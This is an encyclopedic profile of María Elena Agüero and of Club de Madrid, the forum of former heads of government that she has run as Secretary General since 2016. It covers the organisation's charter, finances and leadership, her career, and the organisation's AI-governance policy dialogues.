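# María Elena Agüero, Secretary General of Club de Madrid

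## Club de Madrid and the office of Secretary General

María Elena Agüero has been Secretary General of Club de Madrid, a non-profit forum of democratic former presidents and prime ministers, since June 2016. The Secretary General manages the organisation from day to day and heads its professional staff, the Secretariat. The President leads Club de Madrid and represents it in public. The Members, who are the former presidents and prime ministers, elect the President from among themselves.

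### Origin, purpose and name

According to the preamble to the Legal Charter of Club de Madrid (2024), the organisation grew out of the Conference on Democratic Transition and Consolidation, where serving and former heads of state and government met experts in Madrid in October 2001. The former leaders among them decided to found an organisation that would see the conference's proposals through. The charter contains the association's statutes, in the version approved on 2 December 2024 by the General Assembly, the meeting of all Members. The association's stated purpose is to strengthen and defend democracy worldwide and to help countries make the transition to it. It may hold meetings and courses, publish reports, and advise a state that is moving to democracy, at that state's request.

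FRIDE, a Spanish foundation for international relations, and the Gorbachev Foundation of North America helped set up Club de Madrid, and each still has a representative in its governing bodies. Club de Madrid is legally a Spanish association with public-interest status, which the Interior Minister granted in March 2006. The status brings a special tax regime and means that members of the Board of Directors serve without pay.

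Many documents call Club de Madrid by its legal name, World Leadership Alliance–Club de Madrid, or WLA-CdM. At the start of 2013 the association was still called Club de Madrid para la Transición y Consolidación Democráticas. Under that name it created a separate foundation, the Fundación World Leadership Alliance, on 4 January 2013, according to *Orden ECD/363/2013, de 11 de febrero* (2013), a notice in Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado. The first half of today's name presumably comes from that foundation.

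### Who can be a Member

Club de Madrid describes itself as the world's largest forum of its kind. Its brochure *A World Alliance For Democracy* (2026) puts the membership at 132 people from 74 countries. That is nearly double the membership in 2010, when Club de Madrid announced a new Secretary General and had a little over 70 Members from 50 countries. The brochure is slightly out of date. It still lists Danilo Türk as President, though he left that office at the end of 2025, and it omits Gabriel Boric of Chile, Olaf Scholz of Germany and Theresa May of the United Kingdom, the three new Members named in an October 2026 press report on Club de Madrid's *News* page.

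Former leaders who took part in the 2001 conference could join by saying they wanted to. Those who were in office at the time may be invited once they step down. Anyone else needs a nomination from the Board or at least three Members, and then an absolute majority of the General Assembly. Candidates must have come to power democratically and have "undisputed democratic credentials", which the charter defines as a commitment to human rights, the rule of law and political pluralism before, during and after their time in office. A candidate facing prosecution must wait until the case is over. The Assembly is also meant to balance regions, political camps, sexes, and old and recent democracies.

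Former leaders who return to power can remain Members. Alexander Stubb, Prime Minister of Finland in 2014–2015, has been the country's President since 2024 and is still listed as a Member. So is Hilda Heine, who became President of the Marshall Islands for a second time in 2024.

Besides these full Members, Club de Madrid has institutional members, honorary members and advisers, who may attend the General Assembly but cannot vote. The institutional members are the Spanish foreign ministry and the regional government and city council of Madrid. The honorary members include Ban Ki-moon, the former UN Secretary-General, and Javier Solana, the EU's former foreign policy chief. The advisers are mostly academics and other specialists.

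### Money

Club de Madrid gets its money from grants, donations, subsidies and its own activities. The auditors singled out grants and donations in Club de Madrid's *Independent audit report on the abbreviated annual accounts* (2022) because of their importance. A grant often covers more than one year, and how much of it the accounts assign to each year can change the annual result, so the auditors checked a sample of grants against the paperwork. They gave the 2021 accounts a clean opinion.

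Club de Madrid's finances are modest for an organisation with so many famous members. In 2023 its revenue rose by 30 per cent and its spending by 19 per cent, and the Ford Foundation approved a two-year grant. It ended the year with a surplus of €56,933 and equity (what it owns minus what it owes) of €1,854,841, which it estimated would cover more than a year of fixed costs. For 2025, its *Finance* page reports a surplus of €46,583.61, equity above €2 million for the first time, and financial volumes 20 per cent higher than in 2023.

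In November 2025 the organisation sold two investment portfolios that it had held since February 2022, at a net gain of €136,115, according to Club de Madrid's *Report on Compliance with the Code of Conduct for Temporary Investments* (2026). That gain is almost three times the 2025 surplus. If all of it was booked in the 2025 accounts, the organisation's ordinary work ran at a loss that year; if earlier accounts had already recorded part of it, the result from ordinary work was better. The Board then moved the money into safer investments. At the end of 2025 the organisation held about €1.6 million in bond funds, corporate bonds and Spanish Treasury bills, and it planned to keep that portfolio unchanged during 2026.

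Private donors can also join the President's Circle, a supporters' group that has four tiers of access and visibility and meets the Board once a year.

### How the organisation works

Club de Madrid works on the idea that a sitting leader will listen to someone who has done the same job and has no interests to promote. Its *Methodology* argues that most political leaders want outside advice, but that this tends to come from international bodies, friendly governments or companies with their own agendas, and people in national politics distrust it. Former leaders, it argues, can advise without such agendas. This is the organisation's own case for itself, and former leaders do have parties and old allies. The mix of political camps among the Members probably supports its claim to be impartial more than any one Member's detachment does.

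Members work alone or in small task forces to advise serving leaders, on a single mission or a series of them, according to Club de Madrid's *Anex II Methodology* (2022). They also mediate talks between a government, rival parties and civic groups when these cannot agree. Missions inside a country take place on request. Club de Madrid's 2026–2028 strategy (2026) adds policy briefs and the mentoring of younger leaders, and groups all the work under three headings: democratic resilience, a rules-based international order, and social justice and development. The second heading includes the long-running Imperial Springs Forum, a "track 1.5" dialogue with China, which means that officials and people outside government take part together.

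The main event of the year is the Annual Policy Dialogue, a conference where Members and experts work out recommendations on a single theme. Policy Labs are smaller working meetings on one policy question, often held with a partner organisation. Club de Madrid has used both formats to discuss artificial intelligence and democracy.

Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 20 de julio de 2026* (2026) contains a contract between Club de Madrid and AECID, the Spanish government's development agency, for a regional meeting of environmental defenders planned for 14 and 15 July 2026 in Antigua, Guatemala. Club de Madrid agreed to lead the technical coordination, propose the participants, and write the final report. Neither partner pays the other. AECID covers up to €33,524 of the costs and Club de Madrid up to €42,000, of which €30,000 is for flights.

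### What the Secretary General does

According to the 2010 notice, the Secretary General's core job is to manage Club de Madrid day to day and coordinate the activities it needs to fulfil its mandate. The 2024 charter describes the job in nearly the same words but adds a good deal more.

The Secretary General prepares and submits every report or proposal that needs the Board's approval or must go from the Board to the General Assembly. The Secretary General is also responsible for routine administration and for keeping the accounts in line with Spanish law. Any chapter the association opens in another country coordinates its activities with the Secretary General. If the charter's meaning is in doubt, the Secretary General may interpret it provisionally until the governing bodies decide.

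The office also carries a vote, which is less usual for a chief executive. The Secretary General is one of well over a hundred voters in the General Assembly and also votes on the Board of Directors, where a single vote counts for far more. The Board consists of the President, two Vice-Presidents, one representative of each founding foundation, the Secretary General, and other Members. The English charter allows up to nine of these other Members, while the Spanish statutes of Club de Madrid (2024) allow up to six. Six is more likely to be correct, because the Spanish text has signature lines for the President and the Secretary General, and Club de Madrid's *Structure* page also has six. That would make a Board of at most twelve. The Secretary General must be present for a Board meeting to be valid.

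The Secretary General does executive work and also sits on Club de Madrid's Board, whose members are unpaid. The charter therefore allows Club de Madrid to pay the Secretary General for managing, coordinating and administering, but not for sitting and voting on the Board.

The Secretary General's office is more limited than the President's. The President is the association's legal representative, chairs both the Board and the General Assembly, breaks ties, orders payments, signs documents and can take emergency measures. The President may delegate the powers to represent the association, order payments and sign documents to a Vice-President, another Board member or the Secretary General, but chairing meetings and breaking ties are not among the powers listed as delegable. Agüero was given notarised powers to act for the organisation, dated 18 August 2016, and concluded the Antigua agreement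 under them.

The General Assembly stands above both. It meets at least once a year, elects the President, the Vice-Presidents and the Board, admits new Members, and approves the plan of activities, the budget and the accounts. It also ratifies the Board's appointment of the Secretary General. A President serves a three-year term and can be re-elected once. The charter sets no term for the Secretary General, which helps explain how one person can hold the office through several presidencies.

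The Secretary General must have international standing and be somebody the Members, who include former presidents, could treat as "a peer". But the Secretary General must not be eligible to become a Member, so a former president cannot hold the post.

### Earlier Secretaries General, and three Presidents

Kim Campbell, Prime Minister of Canada in 1993, was Secretary General in the organisation's first decade. She is also a full Member, so the present charter would bar her from the post. Fernando Perpiñá-Robert, a Spanish diplomat, later held the post and handed over to Carlos Westendorp in May 2010. Westendorp had joined the Spanish diplomatic service in 1966 and become Spain's foreign minister in December 1995. He was the international community's High Representative in Bosnia and Herzegovina from 1997 to 1999 and ambassador to the United States from 2004 to 2008.

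These predecessors were already known for their work in government or diplomacy when they joined Club de Madrid, while Agüero came from the organisation's own staff.

Agüero has served under three Presidents of Club de Madrid. Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga, President of Latvia from 1999 to 2007, was in office when Agüero took over the Secretariat and stayed until the end of 2019, according to Club de Madrid's annual report for that year. Danilo Türk, President of Slovenia from 2007 to 2012, followed in January 2020 and served the six years that the charter allows. Laura Chinchilla, President of Costa Rica from 2010 to 2014, took over on 1 January 2026. Club de Madrid lists Chinchilla as Vice-President from 2018 to 2023 and as a Board member for the next two years, so she and Agüero had already sat on the Board together for eight years.

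### The 25th year

Chinchilla's first year as President is also the organisation's 25th anniversary year. At a breakfast with journalists in the Palacio de Cañete, the Madrid headquarters, she set out her priorities for the term and discussed polarisation, disinformation and the effect of technology on democratic processes, according to Club de Madrid's *Laura Chinchilla meets with the press in Madrid*.

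The anniversary edition of the Annual Policy Dialogue took place in Madrid in June 2026, with 26 former leaders from 25 countries. Club de Madrid titled it "Governing and Delivering Global Public Goods in a Fragmented World". Global public goods, such as a stable climate or protection from pandemics, benefit every country whether or not it pays for them. King Felipe VI of Spain opened the meeting. According to press coverage on Club de Madrid's *Media* page, the forum called for a conference to review the UN Charter, under the Charter's Article 109, to "rebalance power" and help international organisations raise money.

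In September Spain's Prime Minister, Pedro Sánchez, received Chinchilla at the Moncloa, the seat of government, and expressed support for the organisation's priorities, especially multilateralism that produces results, according to the government's *Pedro Sánchez destaca la labor del Club de Madrid* (2026). The same week, Club de Madrid (2026) welcomed Boric, who had left the Chilean presidency six months earlier.

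## Agüero's career and appointment in 2016

Agüero joined the staff of Club de Madrid in 2003 and had worked there for about thirteen years when she became Secretary General. Before that she worked in international development, mostly on Latin America. Almost all the public information about those earlier years comes from eight short biographies, two on Club de Madrid's own website and six from organisations that have invited her to speak or to join them. The biographies share whole phrases, so they probably all draw on text that Club de Madrid supplied. Their agreement on a point is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent sources would be.

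### Washington in the 1970s

Agüero has a Bachelor of Science in Foreign Service (an international affairs degree) and a master's in Latin American Economic Development, both from Georgetown University in Washington, according to Club de Madrid's current staff biography.

Early in her career, Agüero was a research assistant at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a foreign-policy think tank that was then part of Georgetown University. There she worked for the Rockefeller Commission on Critical Choices for Americans. Nelson Rockefeller, the long-serving governor of New York, set up the commission in 1973 as a private, bipartisan study of the main policy choices facing the United States.

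She was also a trade policy officer at the US Treasury during the Tokyo Round, the trade talks held from 1973 to 1979 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). About a hundred countries negotiated lower tariffs and limits on other trade barriers, such as subsidies.

None of the biographies gives years for either job, but the dates of the commission and the trade talks show that Agüero cannot have worked for the commission before 1973 and must have been at the Treasury at some point before the end of 1979. The research job probably came first, though the biographies do not all list the two in the same order.

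### The development bank and the UN

Agüero then worked for the Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, and for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's main development agency. She was a project officer, sector specialist and senior adviser, and worked in Washington, Uruguay, Brussels and Paris. The biographies treat the two employers together, so it is unclear which she worked for in each place, or for how long. She presumably held these jobs for much of the time between her work at the Treasury and 2003.

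The staff biography describes her field broadly as economic development, social cohesion, governance, stronger institutions and support for democracy. An older biography is slightly more specific, listing her latest work for these organisations as governance, reform of the state and relations between governments and civil society. No biography names any project, country programme or loan.

The OECD's speaker profile, *María Elena Agüero*, also lists experience with "institutional and funding partnerships" between international bodies, governments and non-governmental organisations. This is similar to her later work at Club de Madrid.

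### Thirteen years on the staff

Before becoming Secretary General, Agüero served Club de Madrid as Director of Special Projects, Director of Institutional Relations, and Deputy Secretary General, according to her staff biography, which gives no dates for these posts.

Agüero appears in a 2007 staff list as Club de Madrid's "Director of Institutional Relations and Special Programs", one of five senior managers under the Secretary General of the time, Fernando Perpiñá-Robert. The others ran programmes, finance and the offices in Washington and Brussels. The list has 22 names, including an intern and an honorary Secretary General, so Agüero was already near the top of a small organisation. It was published on Powerbase, a wiki that is openly hostile to Club de Madrid and calls its output propaganda. That hostility hardly matters for a list of job titles, which probably comes from Club de Madrid's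 own website.

By 2007, then, Agüero was responsible for both areas. They may always have been a single job. Agustina Briano, now Club de Madrid's Outreach and Development Coordinator, joined in 2002 as assistant to the "Director of Special Projects and Institutional Relations", according to her biography on Club de Madrid's website. If that title and date are exact, somebody else held the combined post before Agüero arrived. Alternatively, Agüero may have begun with special projects and added institutional relations later, which fits the order in her own biography.

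Briano's present job gives some idea of what the work involves. She handles institutional relations, communications, fundraising and internal governance, which includes the meetings the statutes require.

Agüero became Deputy Secretary General sometime between the end of 2007 and the spring of 2016. Other members of the 2007 staff were also promoted. Rubén Campos, then assistant to the programmes director, became programmes coordinator in 2010 and still held that post in 2019.

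### The 2016 appointment

In January 2016, Club de Madrid began looking for a successor to Carlos Westendorp, who planned to leave on 1 July. It started with an advertisement in *The Economist*, according to The Diplomat in Spain's *Westendorp to step down on 1 July as chief executive* (2016). Candidates did not have to be Spanish, but had to speak Spanish and English and be willing to live in Madrid.

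According to the article, "the former chief executives of Club de Madrid" were also excluded. The phrase is probably a clumsy translation referring to the Members, since the article also uses "former chief executives" for three former national leaders on the selection team. If so, the condition matches the present charter's bar on former leaders.

The selection team had six people, all of them Members:

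- Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga, the President of Club de Madrid
- the two Vice-Presidents, Jorge Quiroga of Bolivia and Jenny Shipley of New Zealand
- Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, Ricardo Lagos of Chile and Wim Kok of the Netherlands, who had each been President of Club de Madrid before Vīķe-Freiberga

Agüero was already the organisation's deputy when she was chosen through an open, international search. Everyone who had served as President had a say in the choice. The number of applicants and the names of the other candidates are not public.

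The General Assembly appointed Agüero on 24 May 2016, with effect from 1 June, according to the text of the Antigua agreement in the Boletín Oficial del Estado. She therefore took office a month before Westendorp had planned to leave. According to Club de Madrid's announcement, the Assembly elected her and re-elected Vīķe-Freiberga as President.

"Elected" may overstate the Assembly's role. Under the present charter, the Assembly only ratifies the Board's choice, and Powerbase describes the same procedure for 2007. If that procedure still applied in 2016, the vote on 24 May confirmed a decision the Board had already made.

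Agüero was still Secretary General on 27 October 2026, when an item on Club de Madrid's news page named her among the former leaders and health experts calling for more money and political commitment against HIV/AIDS. She had held the post for more than ten years, longer than any predecessor. Westendorp served for six years, and nobody before him could have served for nine, because the organisation was less than nine years old when he arrived.

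### Where the biographies differ

Another, apparently older biography of Agüero on Club de Madrid's website also lists the World Bank among her employers, Geneva among the cities where she worked, and postgraduate studies at George Washington University. It puts her experience at "over 30 years", compared with "over 35" in the current staff biography.

The older version of Agüero's career biography was in use by 2019, when it appeared almost word for word in *2019 Europe Think Tanks Summit Participant Bios* (2019), a booklet from the University of Pennsylvania's Think Tanks and Civil Societies Program. The OECD profile falls between the two versions. It doesn't mention the World Bank, but it keeps the reference to Geneva and the phrase "over 30 years".

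The current version's list of her employers is better supported. All eight biographies include the Inter-American Development Bank and UNDP, but only four include the World Bank. Delphi Forum's *Maria Elena Aguero*, a speaker page for a 2026 event, is one of those four, but it repeats the old wording and so adds no evidence. If the World Bank job was substantial, it would be odd for someone in development to cut it, even from a shortened biography. It is safer to leave the World Bank out of her career history unless better evidence turns up.

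Geneva is harder to judge because UNDP has an office there, so Agüero could have worked in the city without working for the World Bank.

The two accounts of her education are compatible, because the current biography lists only degrees and the older one mentions "postgraduate studies" at George Washington University without listing a degree. She may well have taken courses there, though only one page mentions them.

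The two figures for her experience are also compatible, because both are minimums and the larger one appears to be more recent. Even "over 35" looks low, because she would have reached 35 years by 2014 if the count starts after the Treasury and she left the Treasury by the end of the Tokyo Round. The figure may leave out some years or be out of date.

None of the eight biographies gives Agüero's nationality. The journalist Eduardo González called her Spanish in passing in a 2019 article about Club de Madrid, but that mention alone is not enough to confirm it.

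### Posts at other organisations

Agüero is Vice-President of the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a Brussels-based network of organisations that support democracy around the world. Club de Madrid is a member of the network. Her EPD profile, *María Elena Agüero*, lists both her positions but does not include the date she became Vice-President.

She is also a member of GWL Voices, a group of women who have held senior positions in governments and international organisations and campaign for more women to lead such bodies. Michelle Bachelet, the former President of Chile and now a Vice-President of Club de Madrid, belongs to it too. Agüero points out on her GWL Voices member page, *María Elena Agüero*, that only 22 of 193 countries have a woman as head of state or government and that nearly 120 have never had one. The page is undated, so the numbers may have changed.

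The third post is a council seat at Mercy Corps, an American aid organisation that works in countries hit by conflict, disaster and poverty. Mercy Corps' *Maria Elena Aguero* gives no dates either. It lists her as Secretary General, so it was written no earlier than her appointment in 2016. It also mentions the World Bank and "30 years" of experience, as the older biography does, which suggests that she joined the council some years ago. It is uncertain whether she is still a member.

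## Agüero's part in Club de Madrid's programmes and its AI dialogues

Agüero's best-documented executive work is the 2026 contract with AECID, Spain's development agency, for the Antigua meeting of environmental defenders, people who campaign to protect land, water or wildlife. Club de Madrid and AECID planned for the meeting to bring together civil society groups, government institutions and international bodies.

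The text in the Boletín Oficial del Estado leaves most of the planning to Club de Madrid. Besides proposing the participants and writing the final report, its staff had to draft the concept note and the agenda, prepare the working materials and run the sessions. AECID reviewed the drafts and had to agree to the list of participants. It also provided its own training centre in Antigua as the venue, with meals and local transport. The spending limits break down as follows:

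| Cost | AECID | Club de Madrid |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | €18,891.89 | €30,000 |
| Accommodation | €6,979.71 | €5,000 |
| Food | €3,895.24 | – |
| Local transport | €3,757.16 | €600 |
| Methodology and facilitation | – | €5,800 |
| Insurance | – | €600 |
| Total | €33,524 | €42,000 |

Flights make up almost two-thirds of the combined budget. Each side had to appoint a coordinator for the work, so Agüero's signature does not mean that she ran the meeting herself. The contract, which the gazette published on 6 August, is evidence of what the two sides planned, not of how the meeting went.

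### The 2019 Policy Dialogue

Club de Madrid's work on AI grew out of its work on disinformation. In 2018 it held a roundtable in Riga on disinformation, online echo chambers and hate speech, according to its *Digitalisation and Good Governance*. A year later it devoted its Annual Policy Dialogue to digital technology and AI.

The Dialogue took place in Madrid's city hall on 21 and 22 October 2019, in partnership with the IE School of Global and Public Affairs, part of a private Spanish university. The main donor was the telecoms company Telefónica, whose chairman sat on the opening panel. Three working groups had spent the previous months on draft recommendations:

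- fundamental rights, led by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy
- the data economy and the social contract, led by IE's Center for the Governance of Change
- trust and public debate in an age of disinformation, led by Ipsos Global Affairs, part of the polling company

At the Dialogue, each group held one session on the problems and another on possible policies. Its leader then reported to the final plenary.

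González (2019) reported that on the first day Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga, then President of Club de Madrid, called AI one of the engines of democracy in many parts of the world because it can help with transparency, information and public participation. She also warned about fake news and extremism, and thought Orwell's *1984* was nothing compared with the present. José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, another Member and Spain's former Prime Minister, was gloomier. He argued that recent technology had done very little to reduce violence, poverty or inequality, and wanted tougher data protection laws and much stricter limits on the near-monopoly power of technology companies.

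The joint statement in Club de Madrid's *Digital Transformation and the Future of Democracy* is milder than Zapatero's speech. The Members note that technology giants are gaining power over public debate without democratic accountability, but do not call for limits on monopolies. They commit to promoting a democratic approach to AI and to urging leaders to make rules early instead of reacting to each new technology. They also made the subject a strategic priority for the organisation.

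Rubén Campos, the programmes coordinator, presented the results in Helsinki on 12 December 2019. According to Club de Madrid, he set out four areas for policy: a bill of digital rights with international reach, a review of existing digital law, voluntary action, and education for citizens. He also presented seven measures against disinformation, including protection for elections.

Club de Madrid's event programme *Digital Transformation and The Future of Democracy* (2019) lists no speaking slot for Agüero. Vīķe-Freiberga gave a welcome speech and was listed again for the closing session, and Campos was master of ceremonies. As head of the Secretariat, Agüero was presumably responsible for organising the event, but the programme does not describe that work.

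### The 2020 Policy Lab and the Social Contract for the AI Age

The Boston Global Forum, a think tank chaired by the former Massachusetts governor Michael Dukakis, hosted a dinner for Vīķe-Freiberga on the first evening of the 2019 Dialogue. The forum partnered with Club de Madrid on its next AI event, a Policy Lab planned for Boston in April 2020. Because of the pandemic, the organisers moved the lab online and held it from 16 to 18 September.

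The lab centred on the *Social Contract for the AI Age* (2020), a document from AI World Society. The Boston Global Forum created this network and initiated the document. The *Social Contract* takes an idea from eighteenth-century political philosophy, that the members of a society agree to cooperate for their common benefit, and applies it to AI. It compares itself to TCP/IP, the shared rules that let different computers exchange data over the internet, and aims to connect governments, companies and citizens in a similar way through common norms.

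The document gives rights and duties to five groups:

- Individuals have a right to privacy, control over their own data and unrestricted internet access. They must not hack, spread disinformation or engage in online hate.
- Governments must use AI in ways that are easy to audit, and pass laws to ensure that it benefits society.
- Companies must allow independent audits and face penalties if they break the common rules.
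- Civil society groups monitor governments and companies, and help people pool their data in cooperatives.
- "AI assistants" help people follow the standards, under the control of communities of users.

The drafters also wanted a UN convention on AI, a specialised UN agency, and a Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance to enforce the contract worldwide.

Much of this is vague, but the document proposes a system to evaluate individuals, as well as governments and companies, by how well they uphold the common norms. It also suggests that people could earn credit for good work for society and exchange it for products and services. Together these ideas come close to a social credit scheme, which is troubling and hard to reconcile with the right to privacy in the same document.

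Vīķe-Freiberga signed the contract, dated 9 September 2020, under the name of Club de Madrid as well as Latvia. She had handed the presidency to Danilo Türk eight months earlier, so her signature is weak evidence that the organisation had adopted the text. Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum's *Transatlantic Approaches on Digital Governance* (2020), the final report on the lab, is better evidence, because Club de Madrid commits itself in the concluding remarks to supporting and advancing the Social Contract. When it released the report, Club de Madrid also called on its Members and world leaders to endorse the contract and work to put it into practice.

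Nazli Choucri, an MIT political scientist on the Boston Global Forum's board, presented the contract at the lab and argued for a UN convention. Club de Madrid also backed the idea and wanted the UN Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation to become a convention on AI, though its concluding remarks leave out the proposed UN agency.

Paul Nemitz, a principal adviser in the European Commission's justice department, saw enforcement as the central problem. He called the hope for enforcement at UN level noble and worth working for, but warned that history offers very few examples of it. The Social Contract has no good answer to this, because its Democratic Alliance could enforce rules only if governments first agreed to join it and gave it real powers.

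Several Members took part. Kim Campbell wanted an international system to protect people from deliberate lies, biased algorithms and digital exclusion. Alexander Stubb argued that Europe and the United States should unite on regulation and that the EU's regulatory power would help. Vīķe-Freiberga wanted to be sure that humans, not machines, still govern.

Agüero's name does not appear in the final report or among the signatories of the Social Contract. Türk opened the lab as President, and Milburn Line, a senior adviser on another Club de Madrid project, was master of ceremonies.

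### The 2021 Policy Lab

A year later, from 7 to 9 September 2021, the same partners held a second online lab on an international accord on AI and digital rights, and this time Agüero spoke.

Agüero and Nguyen Anh Tuan, the Boston Global Forum's chief executive, shared the last slot on the final afternoon, "Closing words and next steps", for which the agenda allowed fifteen minutes. The final report, Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum's *Policy Lab Fundamental Rights in AI & Digital Societies* (2021), lists both speakers but does not give their remarks. The press release, the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Global Forum on Fundamental Rights in AI & Digital Societies Ends with Call for Urgent Action* (2021), quotes Tuan but not Agüero. The organisers offered video summaries on a separate website, which may include her speech. She may well have discussed the plans in the report's section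 on next steps, but that section is a joint text and does not record what she said.

Other people led the discussions. Türk and Dukakis opened the lab, and US Representative Robin Kelly gave the keynote speech. Three committees had prepared papers on threats to rights, transatlantic approaches and a possible legal framework. Nemitz led the legal framework committee, which included Türk. Véronique Choquette, a policy adviser at Club de Madrid, helped lead the transatlantic committee, chaired two of the six plenary sessions and was master of ceremonies on all three days.

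According to the press release, the speakers agreed that the world could not wait for governments or international organisations to act. In the more cautious conclusions of the final report, an international agreement would be difficult, and countries should start with small steps, especially across the Atlantic, where they share values. The partners recommended rules that depend on the level of risk, with some controls before an AI system goes into use and audits afterwards. They also wanted developers to be able to explain how their systems reach decisions.

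The report also promotes "AIWS City", which the Social Contract had described as a virtual city run on its principles. By 2021 NovaWorld was developing an AIWS City in Phan Thiet, Vietnam, and NovaWorld Phan Thiet was supporting the lab. The sponsor had a slot to present its work, and the report's conclusions call AIWS City "a practical model" for balancing free speech with a shared set of facts. That recommendation warrants caution because the lab's sponsor had an interest in the project.

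### After the labs

The 2021 lab was meant to begin a series of dialogues and labs on AI and rights that Club de Madrid and the Boston Global Forum planned for 2021 to 2025 (Club de Madrid, *Policy Lab*, 2021). The partners planned to continue at the Annual Policy Dialogue in October 2021 with a session on truth, trust and freedom on digital platforms. The published evidence covers only part of the five years, with no clear sign of an AI discussion in the series in 2022 or 2024. Club de Madrid's project page still describes the yearly meetings as future events.

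On 24 April 2023 Club de Madrid held an afternoon of talks on AI in Spain's Senate with a different partner, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. The programme, Club de Madrid's *Políticas de Inteligencia Artificial (IA) para la innovación* (2023), lists Amazon employees on all three panels and in the opening and closing sessions. Türk and two other Members, Esko Aho of Finland and Jorge Quiroga of Bolivia, also spoke. Agustina Briano of the Secretariat was master of ceremonies. The programme does not list Agüero.

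The tone had changed since 2020. The conclusions in Club de Madrid's *Operationalizing AI policies for Innovation* (2023) deal at length with how to get more European companies to use AI, and recommend that the law intervene "only when strictly necessary". They still cover international cooperation. One proposal, from a UN advisory board, was a global commission on digitalisation modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body that assesses climate science for governments.

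On the international rules that the labs had called for, Sánchez (2026) said in *Speech by the President of the Government of Spain at the opening* that the UN's member states adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, and that the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on governing it. He was opening the panel's first in-person meeting, in Madrid in April 2026. The panel and the Dialogue are for expertise and discussion, so they are closer to the climate-style body proposed in 2023 than to the binding convention and UN agency in the Social Contract.

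The Senate event seems to be the last one that Club de Madrid devoted entirely to AI. According to Club de Madrid, its 2025 delegation to the UN General Assembly worked on "inclusive digital governance" as a global public good, alongside climate stability and global health. That work helped prepare the 2026 Annual Policy Dialogue. Club de Madrid's *National Influencer Code Summit 2026 in South Africa to Strengthen Democracy* (2026) covers a summit about democracy in the digital age.

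Agüero's most direct link with AI in 2026 is a seat on the advisory board for the Americas chapter of the Universal AI Awards, which Club de Madrid lists in its media coverage. The awards have three regional editions, the last in Miami around the time of the G20 summit there, according to the organisers, Knowledge Networks (2026). According to the coverage, the board helps shape how the awards are run and how they promote responsible AI. The coverage includes no comment on AI from Agüero.

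### Agüero's own statements

Agüero has spoken more clearly about women in politics. On her GWL Voices page, she gives figures on how few countries have had a woman leader and comments that "there is still a long way to go".

Her organisation also works on women's leadership. Club de Madrid and UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, run the secretariat of the Ibero-American Network of Women in Politics, which brought together women from 14 countries in Panama in October 2026. In the coverage collected in Club de Madrid's *highlighted media* (2026), it was Michelle Bachelet, the Vice-President, who spoke to the press about the meeting. She talked about the loneliness of political life for women and the problems they share whatever their party.

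Conference organisers have invited Agüero too, but her speaker pages at the OECD and the Delphi Forum do not record her opinions.

Agüero's most recent public position is on HIV/AIDS. On 16 October 2026 Club de Madrid published a joint statement by former leaders including Campbell, Laura Chinchilla and Tarja Halonen of Finland. They called for renewed political commitment, steady investment and stronger action against the disease, to protect decades of progress. Agüero was one of the people behind the statement, so its wording is not hers alone. In May of that year, Club de Madrid and the AIDS Healthcare Foundation had jointly published an article, co-written by Chinchilla, that urged Ibero-American countries to integrate their public health work so that they could respond to crises together.
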